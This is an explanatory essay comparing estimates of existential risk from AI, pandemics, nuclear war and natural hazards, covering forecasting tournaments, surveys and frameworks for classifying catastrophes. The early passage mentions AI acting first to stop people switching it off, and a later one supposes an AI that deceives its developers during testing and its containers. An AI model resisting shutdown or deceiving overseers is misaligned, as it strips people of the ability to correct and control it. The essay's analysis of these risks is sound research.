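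The larger dispute is therefore about what such AI would do. Participants who argued for low estimates said killing everyone would be very difficult to organise, people would defend themselves, and an AI system would have little reason to hunt down the millions in remote places. Others replied that AI would need to succeed only once, might act first to stop people from switching it off, and might use up resources that people need.

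Surveys of AI researchers give estimates between those of the two groups in the tournament, or slightly above the experts'. In a 2017 survey in Aird's database, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, the median was again 5 per cent for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. It rose to 10 per cent when the question specified people's inability to control AI as the cause. Logically, the second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only one of the ways AI could cause extinction.

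### Does the ranking depend on the threshold?

The next table compares the hazards at three levels of harm by 2100. The figures are median estimates from the Oxford survey and the tournament's superforecasters. None of the columns measures collapse.

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead (Oxford) | Over a tenth of humanity dead (superforecasters) | Extinction (Oxford) | Extinction (superforecasters) |
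|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 1% | 0.05% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 0.8% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 4% | 1% | 0.074% |
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 5% | 0.38% |

Of these hazards, natural pandemics are rated the most likely to kill a million people and the least likely to kill everyone, while the reverse is true of AI. Differences between the two groups of respondents cannot explain this change in ranking, because it appears even within the Oxford survey. The superforecasters rate nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

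Forecasters think some catastrophes are much more likely than others to end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' figure for extinction by their figure for a catastrophe gives a rough chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. It is about 1 in 560 for natural pandemics, 1 in 80 for engineered ones, 1 in 54 for nuclear war and 1 in 6 for AI. In the Oxford survey, the median for AI was 5 per cent both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that respondents expected an AI disaster that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone.

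People who accept every number in the table could therefore still disagree about priorities. A government that wants to prevent deaths on the scale of COVID-19 has reason to concentrate on natural pandemics, while someone concerned only with extinction would give them a low priority.

The figures for pandemics deserve less weight than the rest. The organisers left these questions out of the main tournament because their funders feared that discussing them might spread dangerous information, and asked them in separate surveys instead. Seven biorisk experts completed the post-tournament survey. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the experts' median probability for a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity was 0.85 per cent, slightly below the superforecasters' 1 per cent. This was the only biological question on which the superforecasters gave a higher probability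 than the experts.

### How the early forecasts have fared

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress in AI, and that superforecasters did so by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, the average probability given to the actual result was 24.6 per cent among experts and 9.7 per cent among superforecasters.

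The results do not show that the experts are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions, and both overestimated progress in some climate technologies. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting no change, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow trends. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views of any long-term risk.

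The errors do give the superforecasters a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. But even when they assumed it would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at only 1 per cent. Raising that estimate much further would take evidence about how such systems behave and whether people can contain them, and scores on mathematics tests provide little of that evidence.

### Mismatched definitions

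Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, while the tournament asked about extinction by 2100. His estimates are higher, as expected given his wider category and longer period, but the size of the gap varies greatly. His figure is about 1.4 times the superforecasters' for nuclear war, 26 times for AI and more than 300 times for engineered pandemics. Definitions alone are unlikely to explain this variation, since a nuclear war seems at least as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause a permanent collapse that leaves survivors.

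Hadshar overstates the agreement between Ord and the superforecasters in writing that they differ on the levels of AI, nuclear and natural risk but agree on the ratios. Ord rates AI as 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while by the superforecasters' figures it is only about five times as likely to cause extinction. The superforecasters also reverse Ord's order for nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

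The term "unaligned AI" is also unclear. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird asks whether Ord's 1 in 10 covers only systems that deliberately seize power, or also systems that make catastrophic mistakes, serve a malicious owner or upset the nuclear balance. Ord discusses several of these possibilities in his book but does not say which ones his estimate includes. If it leaves some out, his estimate of the total risk from AI could be higher than 1 in 10.

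The hazards also overlap. If an AI system helped someone design a pathogen, the resulting pandemic could belong in either row. In a memo on this danger, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models reached certain abilities. Adding an estimate for AI to one for engineered pandemics may count some disasters twice.

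### Who answers, and how the question is put

People who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend months forecasting it. According to passages from the tournament's full report quoted by readers under the announcement, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where existential risk is a common concern, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

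Selection could also have made the superforecasters too confident. They are a fairly small social group and had often discussed forecasts with one another. Participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other people's forecasts, gave lower estimates of risk. This may not mean that more skilful forecasters were less worried, because Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Knowing their friends' opinions would have helped them do this, whether or not those opinions were correct.

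The form of the question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Percentages may lead people to assume that a sensible answer lies between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute expected a much weaker effect among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect one ten-thousandth the size would change their answers a hundredfold.

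Agreement between estimates is weak evidence too, because the people who make them have often read one another's work. Aird warns that the figures in his database are probably not very independent. Many estimates are also tentative. The AI researcher Paul Christiano put the loss from failing to align AI at about 10 per cent of the future's value, but he called his numbers "very made up" and said he would give different ones if asked again.

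Even so, the estimates in the database differ widely. Those for existential risk from AI range from 0.05 to 50 per cent. For engineered pathogens, Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is more than 10,000 times as high as those from two other sources.

A formal model can still depend on guesswork. David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a disaster, combined the probability of a 10 per cent fall in world harvests with the effect such a fall would have on humanity's long-term future. He estimated that the danger reduced the future's value by 0.15 per cent a year. Sandberg adapted the same model and got 0.00023 per cent, about 650 times less. For the effect of a full-scale nuclear war, Denkenberger had drawn on a survey of 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including Denkenberger himself.

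### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A calculation can be wrong because of a bad assumption or a plain mistake, and an estimate should allow for that. In 2010, Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out how. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the result of the analysis multiplied by the chance that the analysis is sound. The second is the risk if the analysis is unsound. When the result is very small, the second term can be far larger than the first.

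The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by a natural pandemic at 0.0018 per cent. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the reasoning behind this estimate is badly wrong, and the true risk in that case is 1 per cent, that possibility adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, more than five times the original estimate. To defend such a low figure, a forecaster needs to be very sure of the argument as well as its conclusion.

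The same modest doubt hardly affects a high estimate. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that Ord's reasoning about AI is wrong and the true risk is zero, his estimate falls only from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. It falls substantially only if his reasoning is probably wrong. Many sceptics think it is, but the formula can't show whether they are right, because P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, is itself a judgement.

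### Are rough numbers better than none?

The philosopher David Thorstad, who has criticised Ord's pandemic figures as poorly supported, also questions what follows from a high estimate. Suppose each century humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same extinction risk r. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r) ÷ r. At Ord's estimate of 1 in 6, this is only 5v, because humanity would probably not last long.

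If people eliminated all of this century's risk but later centuries remained just as dangerous, the value would rise by v, one century's worth, to v ÷ r, or 6v. The gain would be the same if the risk were 1 in 1,000, so in this model a higher risk estimate does not make eliminating this century's risk more valuable.

Ord expects the risk to change. He told 80,000 Hours that humanity can survive a danger this large for only a handful of centuries, so it will either fail or learn to reduce the risk. If the risk later became very low, surviving this century would be worth vastly more than v. This answers the objection but relies on a forecast about distant centuries, which is even harder to test than the 1 in 6 estimate.

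The statistician Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, doubts the 1 in 6 figure. He distinguishes calibration (whether events given a 1 in 6 chance happen one time in six) from discrimination (whether the more likely events rank higher). Weather forecasters can check their calibration every day, but nobody can check it for extinction. He suggests treating Ord's figures as a ranking. Even the ranking may be unreliable, since the superforecasters put nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the opposite order.

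Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets can be partly checked against physical evidence. Stern cites a 2022 calculation, based on impacts on the Moon, that puts the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet is 300 times higher. Part of the gap might come from smaller impacts that cause a permanent collapse rather than extinction. Still, Ord's margin of a factor of 3 looks narrow even for the hazard with the best physical evidence.

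The best defence of rough numbers is that people have to choose between risks anyway, and words can hide how much they disagree. One person might call a 1 in 10 risk "serious" and another might use the same word for 1 in 10,000. Aird thinks Ord's table helps readers find the estimates they dispute, though he worries that they will anchor on its numbers. Splitting the AI estimate into arrival and loss of control similarly shows that Ord and the superforecasters disagree mainly about loss of control.

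Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind such estimates in 2020. They found no single best method, but complained that researchers often repeated figures from poorly applied methods when better ways to estimate the risk existed. In a reply, Seth Baum agreed with much of this and added that the easiest methods tend to give the worst results. Asking a group of people for an estimate takes minutes, while modelling each step to a catastrophe can take years.

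Baum also argued that only some decisions require a probability. If a direct line between two governments is cheap and makes an accidental war less likely, it is worth having whether the annual risk of war is 0.05 or 1 per cent. Probabilities matter more when expensive measures compete for the same money, but they do not settle the choice. The tournament's superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, but when the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 new researchers, they gave AI the largest share, perhaps because they thought few people were already working on it.

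## Does the division between ancient and modern hazards hold up?

The division helps show what people can prevent, but it is a poor guide to how much harm a hazard could do today. Calling a hazard ancient can mean that its trigger is old, that people have always been vulnerable to it in the same way, or that humanity has a long record of surviving it. All three are true of a large asteroid impact. A solar storm also has an old trigger, but the power grids it could damage are less than 150 years old, so people learned almost nothing from prehistoric storms about surviving one now.

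Baum suggests that it may help to abandon the distinction between natural and anthropogenic risks. He argues that many of the same measures protect against both kinds, and that the line between them is blurred because people's choices affect the outcome of almost every natural hazard. The only exception he finds is a stellar explosion near the Earth, which might happen about once in 300 million years and which present-day civilisation would have no hope of surviving.

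Human activity can also make a natural hazard less likely. A new ice age would severely test a civilisation that arose in a warm period, but scientists expect greenhouse gas emissions to postpone the next one by 30,000 to 500,000 years.

### Solar storms

A solar storm begins when the Sun throws out radiation, fast particles or huge clouds of electrically charged gas. When a cloud reaches the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field and drives electric currents through long conductors such as power lines and pipelines. People on the ground feel nothing, so storms like the Carrington event did almost no harm before the telegraph. Such storms can now disrupt power grids, satellites, railways and aviation.

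A solar storm could also mislead people who control weapons. In May 1967, one interfered with an American missile-warning system in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming the radar ahead of an attack. A storm of the same strength a century earlier could not have started a nuclear war.

A superflare, a far stronger outburst, might harm living things directly by destroying ozone and abruptly raising temperatures. One hypothesis is that superflares cause mass extinctions about once every 20 million years, though astronomers do not know whether the Sun can produce them. Humanity's long survival is useful evidence about the risk from superflares, which would have killed people in any era, but not about the risk from ordinary solar storms.

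### Asteroids mistaken for attacks

An asteroid explodes with the force of a nuclear weapon every few years to every few decades. Before 1945, such an explosion could harm only people near it, but a nuclear-armed state might now mistake it for an attack. Baum found seven military reactions from 1990 to 2018, or about one every four years.

Baum does not estimate how often such an incident would lead to war. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 per incident, the annual risk would be about 1 in 4,000, or 0.025 per cent. That is roughly half the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe implied by the superforecasters' 2024 estimate, which seems a lot for one unusual cause. At 1 in 100,000 per incident, the annual risk would be about 1 in 400,000. His count also includes any kind of military reaction, so the seven incidents were not necessarily near misses.

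The easiest way to prevent such a war is to improve the warning systems so that military officers learn quickly what has exploded. Finding and deflecting every small asteroid would be harder. Astronomers have found more than 90 per cent of the large asteroids that pass near the Earth, but a smaller share of the small ones. Deflection also brings its own risk, because someone could use the same kind of space mission to steer a harmless asteroid towards the Earth. Baum thinks this is unlikely, since anyone who wanted to do so much harm would have easier means.

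These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a hazard merely because it is natural, but a weaker reason to abandon the distinction between ancient and modern hazards. The storms and asteroids still come from space, and only people's vulnerability to them has changed. Baum also leaves open whether these risks are as large as the ones people create, and describes his conclusions about their size as tentative.

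### Why Ord keeps the distinction

Ord agrees that people are part of nature, so in one sense everything is natural. He told 80,000 Hours that he draws the line in a convenient place, around the risks that the track-record argument applies to. That is why he leaves out natural pandemics. His line depends on the available evidence as well as the cause of the risk.

By that test, Ord's natural category is still too broad, because it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. A solar storm that permanently ended industrial civilisation would count as a natural existential catastrophe, but humanity's 200,000 years of survival could not have ruled it out. Ord could reply that the survivors would almost certainly rebuild, but that is a separate argument with much less evidence supporting it.

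The record of a modern hazard is short and can go out of date. Ord points out that perhaps only a small number of people have ever had the means to cause a biological disaster. Their restraint is weak evidence about a world in which a hundred times as many people could cause one.

The distinction also identifies the triggers that people could choose not to create. Governments cannot prevent a volcanic eruption, but they can dismantle warheads, and companies can decide not to release an AI system. But people often fail to control what they have made. According to 80,000 Hours, the foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a British research facility in 2007 through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory made repairs and kept its licence, and the virus leaked again two weeks later.

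### Other ways to sort the risks

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) sorts risks by which critical system would fail, how the failure would spread around the world, and why people would not prevent or limit it. It does not start with a hazard's age. A critical system is one whose disruption could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form, such as the food supply. In the paper's example, an asteroid raises a cloud of dust that spreads through the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight crops need, and people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

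Nuclear wars and supervolcanic eruptions could also ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. Research on foods that need little light would therefore help after any of the three disasters, and people who studied each one separately might undervalue it. Avin and colleagues add that a measure that works against several hazards is not automatically the best, since its cost and the probability of each hazard also matter.

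Avin and colleagues' scheme also separates disasters that look alike. One pandemic might start because a government spent too little on monitoring animal disease, and another because a laboratory accidentally released a virus. Both could harm the same organs and spread through the same airports, but different reforms would have prevented them. Avin and colleagues also consider age, distinguishing threats as old as humanity, threats that population growth has made more likely, and threats that came with new technology. They put natural pandemics in the second group.

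Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, think researchers have paid too much attention to spectacular hazards and too little to the weaknesses that would let smaller ones bring down a society. They express the risk as a product of the three components that disaster specialists separate:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Taken literally, the formula means halving vulnerability would halve the risk from either a solar storm or a cyberattack. But they propose no units for the three terms, so it is useful as a checklist but can't produce a probability. They also accept that a few hazards would be so extreme that vulnerability would hardly matter.

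Liu and colleagues then ask why each vulnerability exists. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food. Others exist because nobody has built a defence, because people built something carelessly, or because someone wants the weakness to remain. They count centralised, uniform power grids as careless design. Their example of a deliberate weakness is launching missiles on warning of an attack, a policy that strengthens deterrence but makes an accidental war more likely. They also list misaligned AI as deliberate, which is odd because developers rarely want a system to have the wrong goals.

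Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), follow a disaster through three stages at which people might stop it. Prevention keeps it from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is then:

P(extinction) = P(disaster starts) × P(it becomes global, if it starts) × P(it kills everyone, if it becomes global)

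With illustrative chances of 10 per cent, 10 per cent and 1 per cent, the result is 1 in 10,000, and halving any one of them would halve the result. The first improvements at each stage are usually the cheapest, which is a reason to work on all three. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend substantial spending on each. But the defences may fail together. An AI system that could deceive its developers during testing might also deceive the people trying to contain it.

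Cotton-Barratt and colleagues keep "natural" as one kind of origin. They divide the other risks by how many people it takes to cause them and whether those people foresee or intend the harm. Terrorists releasing an engineered virus is a malicious risk. A nuclear war that starts with a technical fault is an accident risk, while other wars are conflict risks. They mention advanced AI as a possible "unseen" risk, meaning that the few people responsible do not know their work could be so harmful. After the incidents of 2026, developers could hardly claim not to know, so an AI disaster now would more likely be an accident or an attack.

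They also give a good reason to keep asking about origins. Natural and engineered pandemics may need different policies even if they spread the same way and affect the same systems.

*Apocalypse Next* (Davies, 2024) deals most directly with the hazards that fall between ancient and modern. Davies, a historian at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, separates continuing natural risks from "exacerbated or accelerated" ones. The second class suits natural pandemics well, but its name covers two different changes. More contact with animals can make outbreaks more frequent, while dependence on electricity makes the same solar storm more harmful. Reducing contact with animals would address the first problem, and stronger power grids would address the second.

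The table shows how each scheme would classify the three cases. Where the researchers did not classify a case themselves, the entry is based on their definitions or class names.

| Scheme | Natural pandemic | Nuclear winter | AI-triggered collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Harms the body; spreads by contact and travel; disease monitoring fails | Harms the food supply; soot spreads through the air; diplomacy or warning systems fail | Harms essential services; spreads through digital networks; safety controls fail |
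| Liu and colleagues | Vulnerability from travel and social customs | Deliberate vulnerability, if missiles can be launched on warning | Vulnerability from uniform, insecure networks |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Natural origin | Accident or conflict | Unseen risk, accident or malicious attack |
| Davies | Worsened natural risk | Human ill will | New technology |

### When disasters coincide

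These schemes are easiest to apply to one hazard at a time, but hazards can overlap. Suppose a nuclear winter or a large eruption causes a five-year food crisis. If a severe pandemic has a 1.6 per cent chance of starting each year, as Fan and colleagues estimated for influenza, the chance that at least one starts during the crisis by coincidence is about 8 per cent. If hunger and migration tripled the annual chance, the five-year chance would be about 22 per cent.

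The pandemic would probably also kill more people than usual. Hungry people are more likely to die of an infection, and sick farm workers cannot bring in a harvest. The remedies conflict too, because countries may close their borders to slow a disease when they need trade to share scarce food.

Some mass extinctions probably had more than one cause. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the asteroid of 66 million years ago struck a world already under stress from enormous volcanic eruptions in India. A modern disaster could likewise make an ancient hazard worse. After a nuclear war, for example, the survivors might be unable to organise a mission to deflect an asteroid, though one would be very unlikely to arrive at that time.

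Other conditions raise many risks without being hazards of this kind. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord estimates that the prospect of war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century. That is over 100 times his total for all natural hazards. A great-power war might lead to nuclear attacks, or push governments to use new weapons before they understood the dangers. Ord's table already spreads this added risk across its rows, so a separate row for war would count some disasters twice.

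Systemic risk researchers treat the connections between countries and industries as a source of danger. In a food crisis, each country that bans exports pushes up prices elsewhere and gives its neighbours a reason to ban them too. A modest fall in the harvest can then become a large fall in trade, even though each government is only trying to feed its own people. Some researchers use the term "polycrisis" for several crises that make one another worse. If a drought, export bans and a banking collapse together brought down a civilisation, there might be no single trigger to classify as ancient or modern.

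ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a criticism from this field that early work on global catastrophes focused on hazards and neglected vulnerability and the ways a shock can grow. The criticism is fair, but connections also protect people, since trade moves food from places with good harvests to places with bad ones. It can be hard to tell beforehand which links would spread a crisis and which would relieve it. The review also describes extinction as very difficult to bring about, even through several disasters combined.

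### Whose idea of catastrophe?

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object to the values behind the field's main definition of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's definition includes the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable" development. Cremer and Kemp argue that his idea of a desirable future draws heavily on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and that most people in the world would probably not share his idea. They also warn that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian rule.

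The first criticism affects how people judge modern technology. Someone who rejects Bostrom's ideal could consider a safe, technologically modest future a success, even though it would be a catastrophe by his definition.

One reply is that much of the subject does not depend on this ideal. Whether a nuclear winter would kill billions is a matter of fact, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins limit their review as far as possible to what could kill everyone and how likely it is. They also point out that Bostrom's definition leaves "desirable" open to interpretation, so people can accept the definition without sharing his hopes. They cite Bostrom as giving the same warning about extreme measures. These replies work better for extinction than for a flawed future, because identifying a flawed future requires a value judgement.

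Other critics object to treating humanity as a single agent. "Anthropogenic" can imply that everyone shares responsibility for nuclear arsenals and advanced AI, when a few countries produced them and the whole world bears the risk. "Modern" avoids that implication but does not identify who is responsible either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly address this by separating dangers that a few people can create from those that require millions.

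### Eight hazards by trigger and vulnerability

The next table sorts eight hazards by the age of the trigger and the age of the vulnerability. A vulnerability is old if the hazard would harm people through needs they have always had, such as food or a working immune system, and new if it would harm them through something they have depended on only since industrialisation.

| | Old vulnerability | New vulnerability |
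|---|---|---|
| **Old trigger** | Natural pandemic; supervolcanic eruption; large asteroid impact | Solar storm; small asteroid mistaken for an attack |
| **New trigger** | Engineered pandemic; nuclear winter | AI attack on power and payment networks |

For hazards with an old trigger and an old vulnerability, the past is some guide to how often they occur and how much harm they do. People can prevent some of them by reducing risky contact with animals or deflecting an asteroid. However, 80,000 Hours notes that no known method would work on an asteroid large enough to cause extinction, and nobody can stop a supervolcano. Food reserves, disease monitoring and the ability to make vaccines quickly are therefore essential.

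The past is a guide to how often solar storms and small asteroids strike, but not to the damage they would do today. People cannot stop the storms, but they can reinforce power grids, keep spare equipment, and give military officers better information and more time to make decisions.

For engineered pandemics and nuclear winter, past epidemics and famines give some idea of the harm, but there is little or no record of how often the triggers occur. Prevention deserves more emphasis than it does for natural disasters because people can control the triggers through arms reductions, laboratory rules and limits on dangerous research. If prevention fails, many preparations for natural disasters will still be useful. For example, survivors of a nuclear winter would need much the same food as survivors of a large eruption.

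There is no useful record of AI attacks on essential networks, but people choose how much access to give AI systems and whether hospitals, banks and power companies can work without them. Keeping manual controls and independent backups is easier than restoring them after the staff who knew how to use them have left.

The trigger therefore matters most for prevention, while the vulnerability matters most for resilience. This supports Ord's reason for keeping the distinction, that it identifies the dangers people could avoid creating. It also supports Baum's advice to give the distinction less weight when preparing for a disaster, because stronger infrastructure, local self-sufficiency and emergency plans would help against both old and new hazards.

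The grid leaves out exposure, which air travel has changed for natural pandemics. A hazard can also belong in more than one cell. A volcanic eruption is an old trigger, for example, but it can do much of its damage through new vulnerabilities. In 2010, the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull ejected about 1/20,000 as much material as Toba had, yet it shut down air travel across northern Europe. Baum cites research on seven places where even a moderate eruption could disrupt the world economy, including the shipping lanes of the Strait of Malacca and the semiconductor factories of Taiwan.

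*No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe, found none that was resilient to them all. Australia did well across the widest range, but it would still need trade and international cooperation. According to the study, the most common strengths are isolation, self-sufficiency, good government and decentralised systems, but these can conflict. An island that closes its ports may keep out a pandemic, but it could then run short of the fuel and spare parts it needs to grow food.
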